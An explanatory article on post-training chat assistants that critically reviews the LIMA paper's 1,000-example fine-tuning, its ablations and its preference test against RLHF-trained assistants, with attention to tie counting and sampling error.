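# Small curated demonstration sets compared with RLHF-trained assistants

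## How chat assistants are trained and compared

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers train in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet, and becomes a *base model*. *Post-training* is everything developers then do to turn the base model into an assistant. Its two classic kinds of data are demonstrations, which pair a prompt with a response the model should learn to give, and people's choices between responses the model has written. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Meta and three universities, reported that a base model tuned on only 1,000 chosen demonstrations was competitive in preference tests with assistants trained with human feedback. Researchers still disagree about how much of such a result comes from the demonstrations, how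 much from the base model and how much from the way people judged the answers.

### What a base model does with a question

A base model continues text, and an answer is only one way to continue a question. In an example from RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a base model may follow "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy, as if writing a quiz. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows a real output from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same base model, gave Bush's name and dates in office and stopped.

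*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual problems with a base model's responses: it repeats the question, invents further questions, adds unrequested background, or answers in a way that people find incoherent or unhelpful. GPT-3, the base model that OpenAI released in 2020, shows several of these problems in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments. When asked what a list was for in a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. The researchers chose these prompts to make a point but did not select among the outputs. They report that GPT-3 does answer the coding question about half the time, so it could answer that question,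 but not reliably.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest remedy is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT): show the model demonstrations and train it to reproduce the responses. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a demonstrated response the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training penalises it according to how little probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) defines the standard loss as an average over all the demonstrations. For a single demonstration it comes to:

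$$\text{loss} = -\big(\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_T\big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the demonstrated response, and $p_t$ is the probability the model assigns to token $t$ of the response, given the prompt and the preceding response tokens. A token assigned a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one assigned 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss.

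Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that SFT counts only the response tokens, so the model does not learn to write the user's half of the conversation, and that it starts from the pretrained weights rather than random ones. SFT can change a model's behaviour quickly. In an exercise that accompanies the RLHF Book, a student tunes a base model with one billion parameters (adjustable weights) on a set of demonstrations called No Robots. The model at first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it gives short answers and stops.

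### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

SFT teaches the model to imitate one particular response. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses comparisons of whole responses to teach the model which ones people prefer and which to avoid. The historical template for the method is InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built from GPT-3 in three steps, with the help of about 40 contractors.

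1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors wrote the responses they wanted to see, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with their responses. This is ordinary SFT.
2. **Reward model.** For another 33,000 or so prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from the models under training. The team used the rankings to train a second model, the *reward model*, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number.
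3. **Reinforcement learning.** The SFT model wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the SFT model's weights towards responses that score well.

The reward model learns its scores $r$ from the assumption that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of a person's choice:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

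where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means that a contractor should prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. Because the reward model is only a stand-in for the contractors, an assistant that chases its scores too hard can end up with responses that score well and read badly. The team therefore subtracted a penalty that grows as the assistant drifts away from the SFT model. They also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, since reinforcement learning on its own had lowered the model's results on several public language tests.

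Developers have since added to the training process. Lambert describes current post-training as SFT, followed by preference training with RLHF or a related method, and then reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

### What each stage cost, and the Alpaca recipe

Post-training took far less computation than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues put the pretraining of GPT-3 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one such unit is a day's work for a machine that performs a million billion operations a second). Supervised fine-tuning of the same model took 4.9, about 0.1% of that, and reinforcement learning took 60. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI argued that because the procedure uses less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, it has little room to teach new capabilities and can be thought of as a way to "unlock" those GPT-3 already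 had. Zhou and colleagues made a similar but stronger claim sixteen months later. The argument is only suggestive, since a small amount of training on the right material might still teach a model a good deal.

The labour was harder for a university to supply. OpenAI had to screen and instruct its contractors, answer their questions in a shared chat room and pay for tens of thousands of rankings. It also drew most of its prompts from customers of its own product, a source universities lack. Zhou and colleagues describe the field in early 2023 as relying on instruction tuning with several million examples and RLHF over millions of interactions with annotators. Meta had just released its LLaMA base models to researchers, so an academic group could start from a strong model that someone else had paid for, leaving post-training as the remaining expense. Many groups could then build a competitive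 assistant if a modest set of demonstrations was enough to replace the full feedback process, which few outside the large companies could carry out.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) became the usual cheap recipe. It started with 175 prompts and human-written responses, and gave samples of them to text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's assistants, as examples for writing more. This produced 52,000 demonstrations for less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model, with seven billion parameters, then took three hours on eight processors and cost under $100. The five student authors compared the answers of Alpaca and text-davinci-003 blind, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. The result surprised them, and they cautioned that the test was limited in scale and diversity. They also noticed that Alpaca seemed to make things up more often than text-davinci-003, and that its answers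 had the same short style.

Lambert writes that many papers after ChatGPT presented limited fine-tuning as an approximation to RLHF, and that later work has repeatedly shown that developers cannot easily do without RLHF and related methods. The RLHF Book recommends around a million prompts for the supervised stage, but says that small, focused sets do well when the goal is chat alone, without harder skills such as mathematics or code. These are a practitioner's summaries, and the experiments behind them need a closer look.

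### Steering a model without training it

*In-context learning* is even cheaper than Alpaca because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The user places a few worked examples in the prompt before the real question, and the base model continues the pattern. If the prompt contains two questions, each followed by a helpful answer, the model tends to give a helpful answer to a third. Without the examples, the base model behaves as it did before.

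To compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 more fairly, Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt that helped it follow instructions. Two team members each spent an hour looking for the best prompt, and the team used the one with the highest reward-model score.

### Preference tests, judge models and benchmarks

In a *preference test*, a judge compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one or calls a tie. A system's *win rate* is the share of comparisons it wins, which depends on how researchers treat ties. These tests suit assistants because most of what people ask for, such as a travel plan or a letter, has no single right answer. However, judges do not always agree. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

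Human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a *judge model*, a strong language model that picks the better of two responses or scores a single response. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, checked this practice against the judgments of 58 people, mostly graduate students, on a set of 80 two-part questions called MT-Bench. On the first part of the questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human judges 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, those figures fell to 66% and 63%, where guessing would give 33%. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another, but that level of agreement was lower than the 85% figure suggests. Judge models also have biases, including a tendency to favor longer responses, and *When Consistency Does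 Not Mean Reliability* (2026) still treats human preference as an important reference for checking them.

An *objective benchmark* is a test whose answers a program can mark right or wrong. Common examples are MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The two kinds of measurement can give conflicting results. Zheng and colleagues tested several models that all started from the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA base model and had at most supervised fine-tuning. The Vicuna models learned from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online.

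| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | MMLU (% correct) | MT-Bench (GPT-4's score out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, base model | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Alpaca-7B | 4.4 million | 40.1 | 4.54 |
| Vicuna-7B, 3,000 selected conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, all conversations | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |

Fine-tuning Vicuna on three thousand conversations brought the score GPT-4 gave it to within 0.05 points of what the full set achieved, but raised its exam score by only two points, compared with twelve for the full set. Alpaca and the Vicuna trained on the smaller set rank in opposite orders on the two measures, although they share a base model and were fine-tuned on nearly the same amount of text. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found a similar pattern across eight leading models, where judge models' preferences followed people's closely but correlated only weakly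 with fixed benchmarks. Whether a small set of demonstrations is "enough" therefore depends heavily on the measure used.

### The narrow sense of "alignment"

Papers in this literature call post-training "alignment". Lin and colleagues use the word for tuning that makes a base model more like an assistant that follows instructions and suits human preferences. Zhou and colleagues propose that alignment may amount to learning a style or format for interacting with users. In AI safety, the term usually covers the larger problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Ouyang and colleagues aligned GPT-3 to the preferences of a particular group of contractors and researchers, and they acknowledge that their approach does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Evidence that 1,000 examples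 can "align" a model is therefore evidence about the assistant's style and helpfulness, but it is little evidence about the larger problem.

### Three things that can differ between two assistants

Ouyang and colleagues observe that an assistant's behaviour depends on the base model, the post-training data and the post-training method. Alpaca and text-davinci-003 differ in all three. Alpaca was made by applying SFT to LLaMA with machine-written demonstrations, while text-davinci-003 was made from OpenAI's own base model, using OpenAI's own data and RLHF. Their near-tie of 90 to 89 might mean that RLHF adds nothing. It might equally mean that RLHF adds a lot but LLaMA's better pretraining compensated for its absence, or that Alpaca gained some of the benefit of RLHF indirectly, by copying the answers of a model trained with it. The five judges may also have missed a real gap. A larger sample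 would narrow the margin of error but would not help to choose among the first three explanations.

The InstructGPT study compared four treatments of the same GPT-3 base model. Contractors ranked the bare model last, followed by the model with a prompt of examples, then SFT, with RLHF first. In direct comparisons, they preferred the largest InstructGPT to bare GPT-3 85% of the time and to prompted GPT-3 71% of the time. The study also varied the training data while keeping the base model and the supervised method the same. Versions of GPT-3 tuned on about a million examples from FLAN or T0, two collections of public language-processing tasks, did slightly worse than the SFT model, which was tuned on some 13,000 prompts. The researchers attribute this to the public collections' emphasis on classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of customers' requests, while brainstorming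 and open-ended writing made up about 57%. The smaller set also had an advantage because its prompts and the test prompts came largely from the same source.

Even the comparison between the SFT and RLHF models in that study does not isolate the effect of the method, because the data changed too. The RLHF model was trained using rankings on 33,000 prompts that the SFT model never had. A better test of the method alone would compare the RLHF model with an SFT model whose contractors had spent the extra hours used for ranking on writing more demonstrations.

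## LIMA: a model tuned on 1,000 chosen examples

LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment") is the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model after supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 demonstrations, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues trained it to measure the relative importance of pretraining and post-training. In their preference test, crowd workers chose LIMA over text-davinci-003 more often than the reverse, but usually preferred GPT-4 to LIMA. The team read the results as strong support for the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, a general claim about post-training.

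### The hypothesis and its corollary

Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that a model gains almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Pretraining text contains questions in many settings, such as quizzes, exam papers and help forums, so a base model gives some probability to each kind of continuation. The "subdistribution" is the small part of these formats that suits an assistant. For example, a base model might follow a question about the capital of France with one about the capital of Germany. On this view, the model already has the information needed to answer, and post-training only teaches it to do so.

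The team then reasons that if alignment is largely about learning style, one could "sufficiently tune a pretrained language model with a rather small set of examples". LIMA tests this corollary, but its success is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it may seem, because the corollary could be true while the hypothesis is false. For example, 1,000 demonstrations might turn a base model into an assistant whose letters and travel plans people like, while another 100,000 worked maths problems might teach the same model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. The small set would then be enough for chat, but post-training would still have added a capability. The hypothesis covers post-training of every kind and size, so an experiment with 1,000 demonstrations cannot rule this out. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly objects that results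 from a few examples show that superficial methods work to a certain degree, but not how much of alignment is superficial.

The hypothesis could still be true if the corollary were false. A critical forum post, *MetaAI*, argues otherwise, but its conclusion follows only if formats are easy to learn. If a model needed 100,000 demonstrations to learn when to write a list, a poem or a refusal, the corollary would fail even if post-training taught only format. The post also points out that Zhou and colleagues never define "sufficiently", so readers can apply a strict or lenient standard. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) finds the same vagueness in "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats", and treats small training sets as only one of several arguments for the hypothesis.

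### Choosing the demonstrations

Zhou and colleagues wanted varied prompts, with responses in the consistent style of a helpful assistant. They took 750 demonstrations from online communities and wrote or adapted the other 250.

| Source | Demonstrations | Average prompt (tokens) | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 119 | 530 |
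| wikiHow articles | 200 | 12 | 1,811 |
| Reddit stories and poems | 150 | 34 | 274 |
| Natural Instructions | 50 | 236 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 40 | 334 |

The set contains about 750,000 tokens. By these averages, the wikiHow articles supply roughly half of the response text and the researchers' own answers about a tenth, although each group has 200 demonstrations.

Stack Exchange is a network of 179 question-and-answer sites, each on one topic, where users vote answers up or down. The team dropped five niche sites and split the rest into 75 on science and technology and 99 on other subjects. They drew 200 questions from each group, adjusting the sampling so that the different topics had more equal shares. Within each site they took the highest-scoring questions whose titles made sense alone, and kept the top answer if its score was at least 10. They then filtered out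 answers that:

- ran to fewer than 1,200 characters or more than 4,096;
- used the first person ("I", "my");
- referred to other answers or to the site itself.

LIMA also stripped links, images and web formatting from the Stack Exchange answers, but left code blocks and lists. These rules select for style as well as quality. The minimum length of 1,200 characters is about 200 words, so a model that imitates these answers will seldom be brief.

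The team chose each article from wikiHow, a site of moderated how-to guides, by drawing a category and then an article within it. They used the title as the prompt and the body as the response, and replaced the usual opening, "This article", with "The following answer". Popular answers on Reddit tend to be jokes, so the team hand-picked 150 pieces from the most upvoted posts in a forum where users write fiction to a given premise. They also took one example each of 50 tasks, such as summarising and paraphrasing, from Super-Natural Instructions, a public collection of language-processing tasks, and lightly edited some examples to match the style of the rest.

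The researchers often began the answers they wrote themselves by acknowledging the question. Early trials suggested that this consistent format improved the model. They guess that the opening helps the model form a chain of thought, much as the instruction to think step by step does. They also wrote partial or complete refusals for 13 toxic or malicious prompts in the training set.

The team tested the model on 70 questions from Reddit and 230 prompts written by a separate group of its own members. The researchers acknowledge that the two groups of prompt writers had significant contact beforehand, which led them to share some assumptions. The test prompts are therefore less independent of the training data than the division into groups suggests.

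### Training and the choice of a checkpoint

Fine-tuning ran for 15 epochs, or passes through the data, with 32 demonstrations per update and fewer than 500 updates in total. The team marked the end of each turn with a new token, so that the model could learn when to stop without interference from any meaning the existing end-of-text token had acquired in pretraining. They also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage memorisation. The dropout rate rose from zero in the bottom layer to 0.3 in the top one.

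A training run produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, and the developer has to pick one. The usual guide is *perplexity* on demonstrations that the model has not trained on. In terms of the loss defined earlier, for a response of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp(\text{loss}/T)$$

As LIMA trained, its perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange answers rose, but so did the quality of its own answers, as graded by ChatGPT. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that gives every token of the response a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing evenly among four options each time. A rise during training normally means that the model is memorising its training data. Zhou and colleagues saw similar trends with LLaMA models of 7 and 30 billion parameters. They therefore ignored perplexity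 and chose checkpoints by hand, between the 5th and 10th epochs, using 50 development prompts.

One plausible reason for the mismatch is that perplexity measures how well the model predicts somebody else's wording. A tuned model gives low probability to a reference answer wherever it differs from how the model would answer, even if the model's own answer is just as good. Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. In *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024), a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model tuned on 4,000 demonstrations reached its lowest held-out loss, 1.18, after two epochs. By epoch 11 the loss had risen to 2.19, but the model's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic preference test, had also risen, from 16.5% to 29.8%. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports a smaller effect for models that answer questions in several steps, where choosing by loss would have lowered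 the success rate by 2.1 to 6.7 points.

Fifty prompts may not be enough to find a better checkpoint. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared selection rules across 60 fine-tuning runs on mathematics. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss gave accuracy 0.70 points lower than keeping the last one. Choosing by the accuracy of the model's answers to roughly 300 validation problems avoided that drop, but its advantage over the last checkpoint was only 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.35. These results apply only loosely to LIMA, because they measure mathematical accuracy rather than the quality of chat answers.

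Hand selection also brought some human preferences into LIMA, which is described as a model trained without them. Forum users' votes helped to pick 550 of its demonstrations, and the researchers chose the final weights by reading the model's answers. This was a small amount of human judgement compared with the tens of thousands of rankings used to train InstructGPT.

### The ablations

An ablation changes one part of a system to see how much that part matters. Zhou and colleagues ran their ablations on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA because training the large model repeatedly would have taken far more compute.

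For each version, they sampled five responses to every test prompt and asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to grade their helpfulness from 1 to 6. In the comparisons of quality and diversity, each version had 2,000 training examples because the team had found the small model less stable with 1,000. *Self-Prompt Tuning* (2024), which adapted the LIMA data for role-play, likewise states that 1,030 examples are too few to fully fine-tune a model of this size. The number of examples needed may therefore depend on the base model.

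**Quality.** The model trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers averaged 3.83, and the one trained on unfiltered answers 3.33, so the filters helped under this grader. The gap may not reflect quality alone, because the filters removed short answers and first-person answers as well as poorly rated ones. The experiment doesn't show which removal mattered, and the grading instructions make length and layout especially hard to rule out as causes. To move from 3 to 4, a response had to be detailed as well as clear and complete. A 5 went to an insightful response with poor organisation. A 6 required explicit headings, bullet points or numbered lists, so under a strict reading a well-argued answer in plain paragraphs could never earn full marks.

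**Diversity.** The team compared a model trained on filtered Stack Exchange data, where the questions vary widely, with one trained on wikiHow, where every prompt asks how to do something. The wikiHow model averaged 3.49, about a third of a point lower. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two sources may differ in other ways. Response length is an obvious one, since the wikiHow responses in LIMA's own training set are more than three times as long on average. A cleaner test would draw both sets from Stack Exchange, one from a few sites and the other from many, and match answer lengths.

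The team then trained models on 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples. The grades ChatGPT gave their answers stayed roughly level despite the 16-fold increase. This finding is the closest to the paper's title, although the experiment starts at twice LIMA's number of examples and uses a base model about a ninth of the size. The grades could have stayed level because the small model had reached its limit, because ChatGPT's grading missed further improvement, or because the extra examples were too similar to the others. Zhou and colleagues favour the last explanation and conclude that more examples help little without more diverse prompts.

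A judge model's grades can also stay level while other measures improve, as exam scores did when Vicuna's training set grew. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that benchmark performance was still rising as fine-tuning sets grew to as many as 10,000 examples. Preference scores don't always level off either. In *From Real to Synthetic* (2025), an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model kept improving on AlpacaEval 2.0 as its training set grew from 100,000 machine-written instructions towards a million. Those instructions were designed to be diverse and complicated, so the result is compatible with the LIMA team's emphasis on diversity, but it counts against the idea that a thousand or so good demonstrations bring a model to its best performance.

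### The same demonstrations on other base models

In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) make a comparison that the ablations lack. They fine-tuned MosaicML's base models MPT-7B and MPT-30B on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations and, separately, on MosaicML's own Instruct sets. The Instruct sets contain shorter, trivia-like answers, and the one for MPT-30B adds reading comprehension and mathematics. GPT-4 compared the resulting models on LIMA's 300 test prompts. The win rates below exclude ties, which were rare.

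| Base model | Rival training set | Win rate of the LIMA-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 5,000 random Instruct examples | 59.1% |
| MPT-7B | all 59,300 Instruct examples | 54.7% |
| MPT-30B | 1,000 random Instruct examples | 79.5% |
| MPT-30B | all 56,200 Instruct examples | 60.7% |

The 54.7% is close to what chance could produce with 300 prompts, but the results for the larger model are clear. On a collection of 34 benchmarks, the Instruct-tuned models instead beat the LIMA-tuned ones. The size of the training set had little to do with this, since a random 1,000 Instruct examples brought MPT-30B to the same benchmark performance as all 56,200, and 5,000 did the same for MPT-7B. For tests with right answers, this supports the corollary that a small set of examples is enough. The examples had to resemble the tests but did not need careful curation. A small set's content determined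 which measure it did well on.

Mixing the sets gave good results on both measures. MPT-30B tuned on LIMA's demonstrations plus 1,000 Instruct examples came close to the full Instruct model on the benchmarks, and GPT-4 chose the mixed-set model's answers over the LIMA-tuned model's in 46.7% of comparisons, nearly an even split. Jha and colleagues noticed that the LIMA-tuned models wrote longer answers with more bullet points, and they concede that GPT-4 may be biased toward such answers. They also trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

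### Thirty dialogues and six formats

LIMA's original demonstrations each contain one prompt and one response. To test whether the model could hold a conversation, Zhou and colleagues chatted with it ten times and labelled each response as a failure, a pass or excellent. The model often referred back to earlier turns sensibly, but in six of the ten conversations it failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges. The team then wrote ten dialogues, edited another 20 from Stack Exchange comment threads, and fine-tuned a new version from the base model on all 1,030 examples. GAIR's public release, *Dataset for LIMA*, also has 1,030 training rows.

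Adding the dialogues to the training data raised the share of excellent responses from 45.2% to 76.1% and cut failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The new model's conversations as a whole were significantly better than the original's in seven cases and tied in three. In one pair, the user asked where the model would go with a time machine and then asked it to turn the answer into a fictional essay. The original LIMA mostly repeated its first answer about the Moon landing. The version trained with dialogues wrote a story set in ancient Egypt and gave it a title about alien visitors. When the user objected that the story had no aliens, the model agreed.

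This is stronger evidence for the hypothesis than the preference test, because the base model and the method stayed the same and only 30 examples changed. Thirty dialogues are too few to teach a model much about Egypt or storytelling, so it must already have had most of what it used. However, the sample is small, and turns within one conversation are not independent, since an early mistake can spoil later ones. The researchers also wrote some of the dialogues, conducted the chats and labelled the results themselves.

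An even smaller addition, of six examples, similarly improved LIMA's handling of format. Early versions struggled with requests that specified the structure of an answer, such as a summary in bullet points. The six examples had structural requirements, such as a product page with set headings. After training on them, the model wrote a marketing plan with all the sections the user had asked for, although the training data had no marketing plans. The evidence is a few test questions, two of which the paper shows.

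### Limits of the approach

Zhou and colleagues write that creating and choosing such demonstrations takes a great deal of mental effort and is hard to scale up. They also write that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product. It usually answers well, but an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can produce a weak response.

*MetaAI* also criticizes the team for running no standard benchmarks. This matters because the hypothesis is about knowledge and capabilities, which preference tests measure only indirectly. A direct check would run the same benchmarks on LLaMA before and after fine-tuning. Jha and colleagues made that comparison with MPT, and both LIMA-tuned models scored higher than their base models. The demonstrations may have taught the models something new, or they may have made it easier for the models to use what they had learned in pretraining.

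## LIMA's preference test against five assistants

The main evidence that LIMA is a competitive assistant is a preference test. Zhou and colleagues compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of five other assistants as they stood in April 2023. Crowd workers preferred LIMA to Alpaca 65B and, by a small margin, to text-davinci-003, but they preferred Bard, Claude and GPT-4 to LIMA. The paper's abstract reports that LIMA's answers were equal or preferable to GPT-4's in 43% of cases, which combines wins in 18% and ties in 25%. GPT-4 won the other 57%.

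### The rivals and the procedure

The rivals differed in their base models as well as their post-training.

| Rival | Base model | Post-training, as the paper describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | LLaMA 65B, the same as LIMA's | supervised fine-tuning on 52,000 machine-written demonstrations |
| text-davinci-003 | OpenAI's | RLHF |
| Bard | Google's PaLM | not described |
| Claude | Anthropic's, with 52 billion parameters | reinforcement learning from AI feedback |
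| GPT-4 | OpenAI's | RLHF |

Zhou and colleagues trained Alpaca 65B themselves, using the Alpaca data and a larger LLaMA model than the Alpaca team had used. Anthropic used reinforcement learning from AI feedback to train Claude. In this method, a language model makes many of the choices between responses that people make in RLHF.

Team members wrote 230 of the test prompts, based on their own interests and those of their friends. The other 70 were popular posts from AskReddit, a Reddit forum for open-ended questions. The prompts were short, averaging about 30 tokens. Each assistant answered each prompt once, and the team sampled the answers with some randomness, so a second attempt might have been better or worse.

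A crowd worker then saw the prompt with LIMA's answer and one rival's, unnamed and in random order. The researchers asked the worker to imagine having a super-intelligent AI assistant and needing help with the question, and to say which answer best satisfied the worker's needs. The worker could choose the first answer as significantly better, the second as significantly better, or neither. "Neither" therefore covers slight preferences as well as real equality. The researchers later gave GPT-4 the same pairs and instructions.

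| Rival | People: LIMA wins | Tie | LIMA loses | GPT-4 as judge: LIMA wins | Tie | LIMA loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| text-davinci-003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54% | 23% | 23% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 27% | 26% | 47% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 14% | 23% | 63% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 19% | 15% | 66% |

### Ways of counting a tie

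LIMA's "equal or preferable" shares include every tie. Counted the same way, GPT-4's answers were equal or preferable to LIMA's in 82% of cases, and the two models' shares add up to 125% because both include ties. LIMA's share against Bard is 58% by this rule, but Bard won more of the comparisons than LIMA did. Zhou and colleagues kept these figures in the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

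Two common alternatives are to count each tie as half a win for each side, and to drop the ties and report LIMA's share of the remaining comparisons. The table applies all three rules to the workers' choices. Its last column comes from *MetaAI*, the critical post on the forum LessWrong.

| Rival | Ties count for LIMA | Ties count half | Ties dropped | Forum post's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
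| Alpaca 65B | 74% | 63.5% | 67% | 64% |
| text-davinci-003 | 65% | 54.5% | 56% | 54% |
| Bard | 58% | 45.5% | 44% | 45% |
| Claude | 46% | 35% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 43% | 30.5% | 24% | 29% |

The post's author describes this estimate as "eliminating ties", but it divides them between the two models according to what the workers would probably have chosen if the form had made them pick a side. The author assumes that the strength of preference follows a bell curve, and that workers call a tie whenever it falls within a band around zero. Against GPT-4, this assigns about 11 of the 25 percentage points of ties to LIMA and 14 to GPT-4, so the result is close to giving each model half credit for a tie.

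Half credit is also the usual rule in online arenas, where users compare two anonymous models and each vote changes both models' ratings. A tie pulls the ratings together, on the assumption that the models are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on three sets of arena votes, of which 30–40% were ties. How often two models tied had almost nothing to do with how close their ratings were. The type of question mattered more. Ties were 37% more likely on the questions GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective. Ratings that ignored ties also predicted later votes slightly better, even though those votes included ties.

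LIMA's results fit that pattern. Its tie rate stayed between 21% and 25% against all five rivals, while its loss rate ranged from 26% to 57%. If many ties came from prompts that any decent assistant could handle, they are weak evidence that LIMA was close to GPT-4 in ability. The ties still matter to someone who wants to know how often a cheaper assistant would be good enough. The 43% is a reasonable estimate of that, provided the reader knows that it includes slight preferences for GPT-4. The wins and losses are more informative for comparing two ways of training an assistant.

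### Sampling error in a 300-prompt test

The 300 prompts are a sample of what people might ask, and another 300 would have given somewhat different percentages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes error bars as familiar from arena ratings but noticeably absent from traditional question-and-answer tests. Zhou and colleagues give none for their preference test, so the intervals below are calculated from the percentages in their paper.

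Score each prompt +1 if LIMA wins, 0 for a tie and −1 if LIMA loses. The average score is LIMA's lead. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard 95% interval for an average difference of this kind. With $w$ for the share of wins, $l$ for the share of losses and $N$ for the number of prompts, it becomes:

$$(w-l) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{w+l-(w-l)^2}{N}}$$

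Against text-davinci-003, LIMA won about 132 prompts ($w$ = 0.44) and lost about 105 ($l$ = 0.35), a lead of 9 points. The formula gives a margin of error of 10 points, so the interval runs from about −1 to +19, which is compatible with either a clear lead for LIMA or no lead. The lead would have vanished if the workers had switched 14 of their choices from LIMA to text-davinci-003.

Bard's 9-point lead over LIMA is just as uncertain. Sampling error does not cast doubt on the other three results. The interval is 17 to 37 points for LIMA's lead over Alpaca 65B, 21 to 39 for Claude's lead over LIMA, and 30 to 48 for GPT-4's lead over LIMA. Sampling error therefore matters most for the comparison with text-davinci-003, the only assistant LIMA beat that is described as RLHF-trained.

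If the true lead over text-davinci-003 is 9 points, a test would need about 760 prompts to have an 80% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that open-ended prompts, like most of those in the LIMA test, shrink the measured differences between models, which raises the number of judgments needed. The full evaluation set of *HREF* (2024), which compares how well models follow instructions, needed just under 2,000 prompts to separate 90% of the pairs among 13 models.

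These intervals also treat the prompts as independent, but a small group of colleagues wrote most of them, and prompts by the same person are likely to resemble each other. If they do, the real margin is somewhat wider than 10 points.

### How well the judges agreed

The team measured agreement on 50 comparisons that several judges had labelled. Two judges earned one point for giving the same label, half a point if only one of them called a tie, and nothing if they chose opposite sides. Pairs of crowd workers averaged 82%, pairs of one crowd worker and one researcher 81%, and pairs of researchers 78%. GPT-4 scored 78% with the crowd workers and 79% with the researchers. Zhou and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

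Half credit makes these figures higher than plain agreement rates. Judges who labelled pairs at random, in the proportions the workers used overall, would score about 53% with each other. A judge who called every pair a tie would score about 61% with a typical worker. The team also kept only the workers with the highest agreement scores, so the 82% may not hold for crowd workers in general. With only 50 comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of up to 11 points, so the differences between them mean little.

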